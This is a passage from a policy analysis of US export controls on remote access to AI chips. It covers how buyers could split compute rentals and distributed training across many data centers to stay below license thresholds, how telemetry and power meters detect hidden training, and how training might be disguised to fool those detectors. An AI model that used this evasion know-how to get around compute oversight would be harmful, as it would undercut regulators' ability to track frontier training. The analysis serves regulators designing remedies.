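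The company could plausibly find 43 sites, but it would be difficult. ABI Research counted 558 neocloud data centers in 2025, though some are in the United States and others are probably too small. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $140 million. The company might have to negotiate with dozens of operators, and BIS expects each operator to find out who owns a customer of this size.

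The 2026 rule leaves unclear whether BIS counts a data center's Chinese customers together, and the answer also affects the supply of suitable sites. If it does, a site that already rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company could rent only 357 more to Chinese customers. King's lower estimate of what Chinese companies rent abroad, 670,000 H100-equivalents, would then require about 885 sites, more than all the neocloud data centers ABI Research counted. If BIS counts each company separately, twenty Chinese companies could each rent 757 H100s in the same building, and the threshold would limit China's overall access much less.

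Some useful models take so little compute to train that a company would not have to divide the work. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was one of the best open-weight models of its time and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A single site with 757 H100s could perform that many in a little over four months.

### Work that divides easily

A company can run separate copies of a finished model at ten unrelated data centers. In the earlier example, 758 H100s kept about 7,500 AI agents running continuously, so ten sites of nearly that size could support about 75,000. The company only needs software that sends each request to a site with free capacity.

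Generating training data is almost as easy to divide. Each site can produce part of the text and send it to the developer when it finishes. A trillion tokens takes up a few terabytes, which an ordinary business internet connection can transfer in days, while the chips might have taken weeks to generate them.

Developers run many experiments before they train a final model, and most of these do not depend on each other. Egan and Heim's estimate implies that experiments account for half to three quarters of the compute used to develop a model. A customer could divide these experiments among several providers without slowing its research much, although its staff would have to learn each provider's system.

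Successive stages of training also require little data transfer between them. A developer might use one provider for the first and largest stage, called pretraining, and another to train the model further to write software. The developer would only have to copy the model's weights between providers, which for a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each is a 200-gigabyte file. If each provider counted only the operations on its own machines, neither would see the full amount of training. Dividing the stages makes no difference under the 2026 rule, which measures capacity.

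Reinforcement learning is somewhat harder to divide. Several sites can produce the model's attempts at a task, but they periodically need updated weights as the model improves. Rahman still considers it easier to distribute than pretraining, which requires the most communication of any stage.

### One training run across several sites

In ordinary training, a developer divides the data among many groups of chips. Each group processes its portion and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their results so that they all start the next step with the same weights. A large run repeats this process many thousands of times.

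The difficulty is that each update can be about as large as the model itself. At 200 gigabytes, one update takes about 4 seconds over a 400-gigabit connection, a standard speed inside modern data centers. Over a 100-megabit internet connection, it takes nearly four and a half hours, so the chips would spend almost all their time waiting.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), a way to train a model across several sites without frequent communication between them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. If they communicate once every 100 steps, they need about a hundredth as many exchanges as they would communicating after every step. Later versions send parts of the model in turn while training continues, and a 2026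 version lets sites with different kinds of chips work at their own pace.

The copies drift apart while they train separately, so their average is less useful than an update computed together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this loss on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) trained by eight groups of machines on slow connections. When the groups communicated every 100 steps, the chips worked only 36 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the connection. Communicating every 1,000 steps raised this to between 85 and 92 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. With 16 groups communicating every 100 steps, both results were worse than with eight: the chips worked 21 to 34 percent of the time and perplexity was 20.0.

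These connections were about as fast as home broadband, and commercial data centers usually have far better ones. The experiment is therefore a better guide to training on scattered machines from a GPU marketplace than to training at five neocloud sites.

Several teams have trained larger models over the internet. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a US start-up, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 groups of eight H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83 to 96 percent of their time computing, with the lower figure for groups on different continents. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run from 2025 in which participants held different parts of a 7.5-billion-parameter model instead of complete copies.

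*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run by its authors' account. Participants could join and leave freely, so the number of sites was not fixed. They trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

According to Rahman, the participants' chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. The participants also compressed their updates to less than a hundredth of the normal size with very little loss of quality. The finished model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on much more text. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet.

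The table compares the larger internet runs with well-known models trained in the ordinary way. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Trained over the internet? |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
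| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, and since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the gap to today's best models may be larger. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished training about sixteen months earlier. That is fast growth, but frontier developers also increase their training compute severalfold each year. Two runs are too few to show whether models trained over the internet are catching up.

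The compute used in these runs also reflects how many people with chips wanted to take part. A large company with $140 million to spend could assemble far more hardware than a group of volunteers and start-ups. Covenant-72B therefore shows that the method works for a model of that size, but not how large a model it could produce.

Rahman finds that a determined developer could probably exceed every current compute threshold with scattered hardware, although the cost rises steeply for the largest runs. This finding comes from a simulation whose efficiency estimates rest on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates these results to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ operations. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which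 favors strict limits on AI development.

The five sites needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations are well within the number of copies that researchers have tested, although the model would be larger than those in the tests. The 43 sites needed for 10²⁶ operations are not within that range, and a developer would have to solve new engineering problems while paying for tens of thousands of chips. Dividing a run at the EU's threshold therefore seems feasible for a skilled team today, but dividing one at the threshold in Biden's order would be risky.

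### Frontier developers already use several sites

Companies have begun to connect data centers for reasons unrelated to regulation. Google trained its 2023 model Gemini Ultra across several data centers. By November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). Google and the networking suppliers Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks, which join sites in different regions.

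Smaller companies can now buy a similar service. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart. Twelve strands of optical fiber connect the sites, and customers use the chips at both as if they were one cluster.

Much larger networks also appear possible. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov examined a design with 23 large data centers along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, about ten times as much as the largest AI data center operating in September 2026. Sevilla and Troynikov concluded that training one model across all of them was technically feasible.

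Fast private fiber avoids most of the losses that come with DiLoCo, but it does little to help a buyer go unnoticed, because someone has to order the fiber and the operators at both ends know that their sites are working together. These networks are more of a problem for rules that count only one building, such as Biden's interim definition, because a developer could fall outside those rules without trying to avoid a report.

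### Would joint training make the sites "linked"?

Dividing a training run among providers might not keep a buyer below a threshold if the training itself linked the sites, because BIS adds up capacity across linked data centers. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the key part of the definition is that the sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

The two WhiteFibre sites would almost certainly qualify if they were abroad. Their operator sells them as one cluster, and customers can use chips in both buildings for the same job.

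It is less clear how the rule applies to DiLoCo training at five unrelated neoclouds. BIS could argue that the sites share the work of training one model and repeatedly copy its weights to each other, which is a form of replicating data. The definition, as summarized, sets no minimum connection speed. Training an advanced model across five sites also defeats the rule's purpose as much as training it at one large site.

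The operators could answer that their facilities are not connected, because the customer's software is sending files between them over the public internet, as millions of other customers' software does. If that counted as a link, a company might link two clouds' data centers by keeping a backup of its records at the second. The words "as a unified whole" suggest that BIS had in mind sites that operate together, which the sites of five competing companies do not. This seems the more natural reading, but BIS could reasonably adopt the other, at least for sites with a common operator.

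Inference may fit the wording better than training does. A company that runs the same model at ten sites keeps a copy of the weights at each one and sends users' requests wherever there is free capacity. It is replicating data and balancing workloads in the ordinary sense, even though the sites never exchange updates. But again, the customer is doing this, not the data centers.

Even under a broad reading, an operator would need a license only if it knew that the linked sites together would exceed the threshold. A neocloud that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company can see a steady flow of data leaving its building, but it normally can't tell whether the data are model updates, backups or answers to users. BIS might expect it to ask whether the customer is renting chips elsewhere, but the customer could refuse to answer or lie, and one operator has no reliable way to check what another has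 rented out.

### Which buyers could divide their work?

Malicious hackers have little reason to split their purchases among providers, because those purchases are usually far below any compute threshold. They can avoid an identity check only by finding a seller that doesn't perform one or by deceiving a seller that does.

A foreign frontier developer could have avoided the AI reports in the 2024 proposal by dividing a training run among providers, but this would have made training slower and the engineering more complicated. BIS expected the form to take 20 minutes, so only a developer that badly wanted to hide its plans from the US government would have had reason to divide a run. That developer could more easily have rented from a foreign cloud, which had no duty to report. American developers had even less reason to divide their runs, because the proposal exempted those runs.

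Chinese companies have the strongest motive to divide work among providers under the 2026 rule, since their providers apparently need no license below the threshold. A start-up that wants to serve a model to customers in Southeast Asia could use 700 H100s at each of three unconnected sites and lose almost nothing by splitting the work. A single site of that size would be enough to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

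Structuring would work much less well for the largest Chinese companies. To replace the chips in its reported deal with Datasection, Tencent would need about fifty sites just below the threshold. Many small contracts would probably cost more per chip than one large one, and Tencent would have to keep fifty sets of machines running. This might be tolerable for inference but would be a poor way to train a frontier model.

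Dividing work also creates a security problem, because every site that runs or trains a complete model needs a copy of its weights. A company that has spent heavily on a secret model may not want to trust dozens of small operators with it. This matters less when developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba run models whose weights they have already published.

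## What would close the gaps, and what would it cost?

Pooled reporting would do the most to expose customers who split their work among providers. Every large provider would tell one government body how much each big customer rents, and that body would add up each customer's rentals. Requirements attached to chip sales would do the most to cover foreign clouds and resellers. Other remedies address narrower problems, and nearly all of them would give more work to BIS, a small agency.

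| Remedy | Gap it would narrow | Information needed | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reporting | Work divided among providers | Customer, ultimate parent, chips and hours | Clouds with large customers, and the body that adds up the reports |
| Duties passed down from the chip sale | Foreign clouds and resellers | Each reseller's customers | Chip buyers and resellers |
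| Register of large chip holdings | Unknown sellers, and developers that use their own chips | Owner, site, chip model and number | Chip owners |
| Location checks | Smuggled chips | Signed replies from each chip | Chipmakers and data centers |
| Lower thresholds | Customers just below today's thresholds | The same as now, for more customers | Small clouds and BIS |
| Agreement among host countries | Customers who move to a country without rules | Customer records that governments can share | Host governments and their clouds |

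### How banks find divided payments

A US bank has to report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. It must add up transactions at all its branches if it knows they are for the same person. Banks also use software to look for patterns, such as a series of $9,500 deposits or several people paying cash into one account. If someone seems to be splitting up transactions to avoid the reporting rule (structuring), the bank files a suspicious activity report, even if it doesn't know where the money came from.

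These reports go into a single database at the Treasury's FinCEN bureau. An investigator can search it for a name or taxpayer number and find reports from many banks, none of which had to know about the others. In fiscal year 2023 financial institutions filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. Banks can also warn each other about suspected money launderers, because the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from lawsuits when they do.

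Adding up one customer's accounts carries over easily to cloud computing. Heim and colleagues think a provider can fairly easily notice a job split among its own data centers, and Egan and Heim thought providers' existing fraud checks probably already catch customers with several accounts. BIS could use this ability at almost no cost by counting a Chinese customer's chips across all of an operator's sites, linked or not. The Japanese operator with 700 H100s in Osaka and 700 in Fukuoka would then need a license, and could work this out from its own contracts.

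Searching for suspicious patterns works less well for chip rentals than for bank deposits, because many honest companies rent 700 chips from each of several clouds, while few honest people make five deposits of $9,500 in a week. Matching reports is also harder, because a foreign company may have no US taxpayer number and providers would need another common identifier. One candidate is the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that companies use in financial markets. Each subsidiary has its own code, so a report would also have to name the ultimate parent.

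A large training run takes weeks or months, so officials might be able to stop it before it finishes. Bank investigators don't have that advantage with a cash deposit, which takes minutes.

### Pooled reporting of chip rentals

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how a central body could find training runs that have been split up. Each provider would compare its jobs against limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three limits would count as training, and a job above only one or two as "potentially training". Providers would report these jobs under a customer code instead of a name. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the paper suggests a reporting limit of about 10²⁴, because a large run might be split into many smaller jobs.

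The central body would then add up a customer's consecutive jobs, since a customer can stop training at one provider and continue at the next. It would add up simultaneous jobs only if they exchanged a lot of data. If the combined jobs exceeded the limit for total operations or for speed, the body would inspect the customer.

In the earlier example, a company divided a run of 10²⁶ operations among 43 sites. Each site would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so all the operators would have to file reports.

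Seferis and Fist did not test their method on customer records, so nobody knows its error rate. They argue instead that a customer can add fake activity to a training job but can't reduce the computing it requires. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, though they do not think the exact number matters. A database can add up 500 reports as easily as ten, but a missing report is much more likely with 500 providers.

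The speed limit would catch many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than about three years. For 10²⁶ operations, that works out to

10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations per second,

or about 2,700 H100s at 40 percent of their peak. Ordinary companies rent that many chips to serve their users. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay for frontier training.

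The test for data exchange has the opposite weakness. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the sites training INTELLECT-1 communicated only once every 38 minutes. A site that sent a 200-gigabyte update that often for 90 days would send about 680 terabytes, which is easy to notice. But Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates more than a hundredfold, which would reduce that total to less than 7 terabytes. A limit low enough to catch that would also flag many companies' backups. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if sites can train together while exchanging almost no data. The safer choice is to add up all of a customer's large jobs, whether or not they seem to communicate, and accept more false alarms.

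The cost to providers should be modest. A job of 10²⁴ operations takes 1,000 H100s about a month, which costs $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even a $5,000 customer check would add less than half a percent to that. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could run at most about 16,000 such jobs at a time, so officials would receive far fewer reports than FinCEN does. Small providers would have few reports to file, though they would still need someone who understood the rules.

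Customers would worry more about confidentiality. The number of chips a company rents, and when, can reveal its plans for a new model, and a database of every large customer would be valuable to spies. Using codes instead of names protects customers only partly, because someone must be able to match each code to a company. Reporting to a government body keeps the information from competitors, which also reduces the antitrust problem Egan and Heim raised. Officials could delete most reports after a year or two if they found no reason to investigate.

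Pooled reports would not by themselves require anyone to get a license. Officials might learn that a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of three unrelated sites, but each site would still be below the 2026 threshold. To require one, BIS would have to count by customer instead of by data center, and decide which of the three operators needs the license.

### Can a provider recognize training?

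Pooled reporting would be more useful for finding frontier models if providers could tell training from other work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether providers could do this reliably with the data they already collect. Providers cannot tell the difference from billing records alone, but researchers have since had considerable success doing so with power and other physical measurements.

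In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 162 different jobs on nine chip models. They then trained software to recognize which jobs were training an AI model.

Readings from the chip are useful only if whoever controls the machine reports them honestly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore used an external probe, clamped around the power cables of a single H200, to make five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

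Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied metering farther from the chips, at the power supply of a whole facility. Chips that train a model together usually alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated power data.

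| Study | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of samples classified correctly; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% correct in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected for the hardest of four disguises, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% within a day |

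Even with a 3 percent false alarm rate, most accusations can be wrong if few customers are lying. Suppose 1,000 customers say they are not training models, and ten of them are lying. If the error rates for samples also applied to customers, the software would flag all ten liars and about 30 honest customers, so three out of four accusations would be wrong. Watching each customer for longer should reduce the errors, but a provider would still want to ask questions before reporting anyone.

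Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the customer does not control the machine's operating system. That fits virtual machines better than bare-metal servers, whose operating system the customer often controls. An external meter avoids this problem but is harder to install. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. A meter for the whole building is simpler, but it can't show which customer is training. It also detects training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off.

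Disguising training is expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that a developer might fool many simple measurements by making training 20 percent slower. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective disguises against Kimpson and colleagues' meter required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. At those rates, the $140 million run in the earlier example would cost at least $270 million. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the software caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised jobs that ran on several chips. But those tests used at most eight chips, and a large developer could put far more effort into finding a better disguise.

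Even a detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference would do little for the 2026 remote access rule, which covers both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a detector might correctly classify a workload as inference but miss that it is being used for training.

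### Duties that follow the chip

Pooled reporting works only if providers have to take part, and the United States can require this of foreign clouds mainly through the chips they buy. BIS could approve a sale only if the buyer agrees to identify its customers, keep records and put the same terms in its reseller contracts. In the earlier Norwegian example, the neocloud would have to make the Dublin reseller name the Singapore subsidiary before granting access. The company that needs the license would then learn the customer's name, which the 2026 rule does not ensure.

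BIS already attaches such conditions to some exports to China, and the AI Diffusion Rule would also have required certifications from some buyers. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' summaries, the certifications would have covered access through IaaS. For shipments that took the total above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have received the certification before the first export.

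Buyers would pay for most of the screening, but chip sellers would have to decide whether to believe them. A chipmaker has little reason to be strict with a buyer that spends a billion dollars a year. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by having buyers send it their customer lists directly, which would also keep the lists from a supplier that might compete with the buyer. BIS could then check a sample against the buyer's bills and network records.

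Allied governments would probably object, as they did to the AI Diffusion Rule. Limiting the duty to very large rentals would make it easier for them to accept. Reports to Washington would then include an unknown company renting 5,000 chips, but not a German hospital renting eight. Covering chips that never leave the United States would require a separate law.

### A register and location checks

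A register would record who owns large groups of chips and where they are. Biden's 2023 executive order included an early version, separate from the proposed duties on cloud companies. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report any very large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. That instruction ended when Trump revoked the order.

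The register could be fairly small if it covered only holdings above 12 million TPP. Owners outside the five largest technology companies could have had at most about 6,100 such holdings at the end of 2025, and the real number would be much lower because many owners have far more than the minimum. Officials would finally have a list of the neoclouds and data centers they are supposed to supervise, and would also learn about developers that train on their own chips.

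A register does not show who rents the chips, and it goes out of date whenever an owner sells or moves them. Owners might worry that it would help thieves and foreign spies choose targets. The government could keep exact addresses secret and require updates only after a large change. These drawbacks seem reasonable for sites that already need large power connections and construction permits.

Location checks would help keep the register accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own secret key. Nothing can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For example, if a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within

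10 × 300 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers.

The chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, since networks often cause delays.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. More ambitious proposals would have chips verify what they are used for. Lawfare, a national security law publication, says such a system might first appear within individual countries, if the technology proves feasible.

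Foreign buyers may suspect that chips that report their location also contain a backdoor. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about this in July 2025, when American politicians were already calling for chips to be tracked. A simple location check does not need access to the customer's data or the ability to shut down the chip, and outside experts could examine the software to confirm this. But the check would not detect remote use. If Megaspeed's chips really stayed in Johor while Alibaba used them, location checks would have correctly placed the chips in Johor and missed Alibaba's use.

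### Lower thresholds

Lowering a threshold is the simplest remedy to write into a rule. If BIS reduced the 2026 threshold from 12 million to 1 million TPP, each site could offer Chinese customers at most 63 H100s without a license. A company would then need about 516 sites to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, up from 43 today, and 52 sites to complete 10²⁵, up from five.

Splitting inference work across sites would still be easy under a lower threshold, only more tedious. A start-up that needs 600 chips could no longer get them from one site without a license, but it could still get them from ten. The lower threshold also would not reveal who splits work to stay under it.

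The case for lowering training thresholds is stronger. By Epoch AI's estimate, even GPT-5 would have been below the threshold in Biden's order. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would need only

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴.

To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by 96 percent in that time, which would bring in many more developers each year. Most of them would be far behind the frontier by then.

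The burden of a low threshold depends on what the rule requires of customers above it. Requiring a license for every customer renting 64 H100s would be slow and expensive, and small clouds might turn Chinese-owned companies away. Recording such a customer's identity and parent company would cost much less. BIS's 2024 estimate was $39 per account, and even ten times that would be small next to the customer's bill. BIS could therefore require identification at a low threshold, reports at a higher one, and licenses only for the largest customers from restricted countries.

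### Agreement among host countries

An agreement among the countries that host most of the world's AI data centers would cover customers that US export rules largely don't, such as an Indian developer training a frontier model in Germany. The countries would need to agree on what providers should ask customers, how much computing power a customer can rent before the provider should report it, and when governments could see each other's records. Providers would then gain less by moving customers to a neighboring country, and would be less likely to lose customers to one, because providers there would have to ask the same questions.

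International know-your-customer standards for banks took a long time to build. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them. An agreement on compute could start with far fewer members, because most AI chips are in a few countries.

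The Bureau of Industry and Security could persuade some governments to join by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. But these threats could also lead governments to pass laws mainly to satisfy Washington. A government that profits from data centers, for example, may pass a strict law and rarely inspect anyone. European countries would also need a legal basis for sending customers' personal data abroad, though they already exchange financial and police records under specific agreements.

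China is unlikely to join an agreement whose main purpose is to keep its companies away from advanced chips. It might consider one aimed only at hackers or dangerous frontier models. More countries could sign that agreement if it were kept separate from export controls, but it would then do nothing about Chinese companies renting restricted chips.

### Can BIS enforce more rules?

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and $235 million for 2026. Nvidia's data center business now takes in $235 million in about five hours. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received about as much as BIS in 2024, but BIS has to cover everything from machine tools to military electronics as well as AI chips. The president had requested $229 million for FinCEN that year, and it received about $190 million. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024.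 In 2023, a single export control officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

BIS should be able to handle license applications under the 2026 rule. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad, as King estimates, they could have at most about 880 rentals above the threshold. BIS already processes roughly 40,000 license applications a year. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act bars it from charging applicants a fee, so Congress would have to fund any extra staff.

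Investigating operators that do not apply is much harder. After two years, the Megaspeed inquiry had produced no announced charges. BIS could not conduct dozens of such investigations at once with its present staff. Pooled reports and a chip register would help it choose which companies to investigate, but only if it had analysts to read them and staff to visit the sites.

The total cost would probably be small compared with the market. Doubling BIS's budget would cost another $235 million a year, about 0.05 percent of Nvidia's data center sales at their current rate. But taxpayers would pay for it, and Congress has often given BIS new duties faster than new staff.

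### Early reactions to the 2026 rule

Companies had little chance to object before the 2026 rule took effect. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department used its authority under the 2018 act to skip the usual notice-and-comment process. Companies can still comment until 19 January 2027, but that is only 29 days before existing operators need their licenses, so BIS may not revise the rule in time to help them.

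Much of the early public response has come from politicians, reporters and law firms. In a Select Committee on the CCP press release, chairman John Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" and said that America's most advanced chips are not for sale to China. But the 2026 rule lets BIS license large rentals to Chinese companies, and in January the agency replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of H200-class chips to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

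McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described the rule as closing a loophole. The rule does close it for deals as large as Tencent's in Japan, but leaves smaller rentals and unlinked sites largely unaffected.

Morrison Foerster told clients that the industry had not anticipated some of the changes and that they would have major implications for many kinds of companies. It advised clients to consider raising concerns with the government directly or through trade associations. Cloud companies have a lot at stake. At $2 per chip-hour, King's 670,000 H100-equivalents would bring in nearly $12 billion a year. Operators could keep some of that revenue by obtaining licenses, dividing rentals among sites or finding other customers.

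Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes the government for not publishing its evidence against each of the five countries that now need licenses. The article also asks whether better enforcement of the older rules would have achieved as much, and how anyone will measure success. BIS could partly answer these questions by publishing how many licenses it grants, how many sites it inspects and how often it finds an undeclared Chinese customer. Some evidence about particular countries may have to stay secret while investigations continue.
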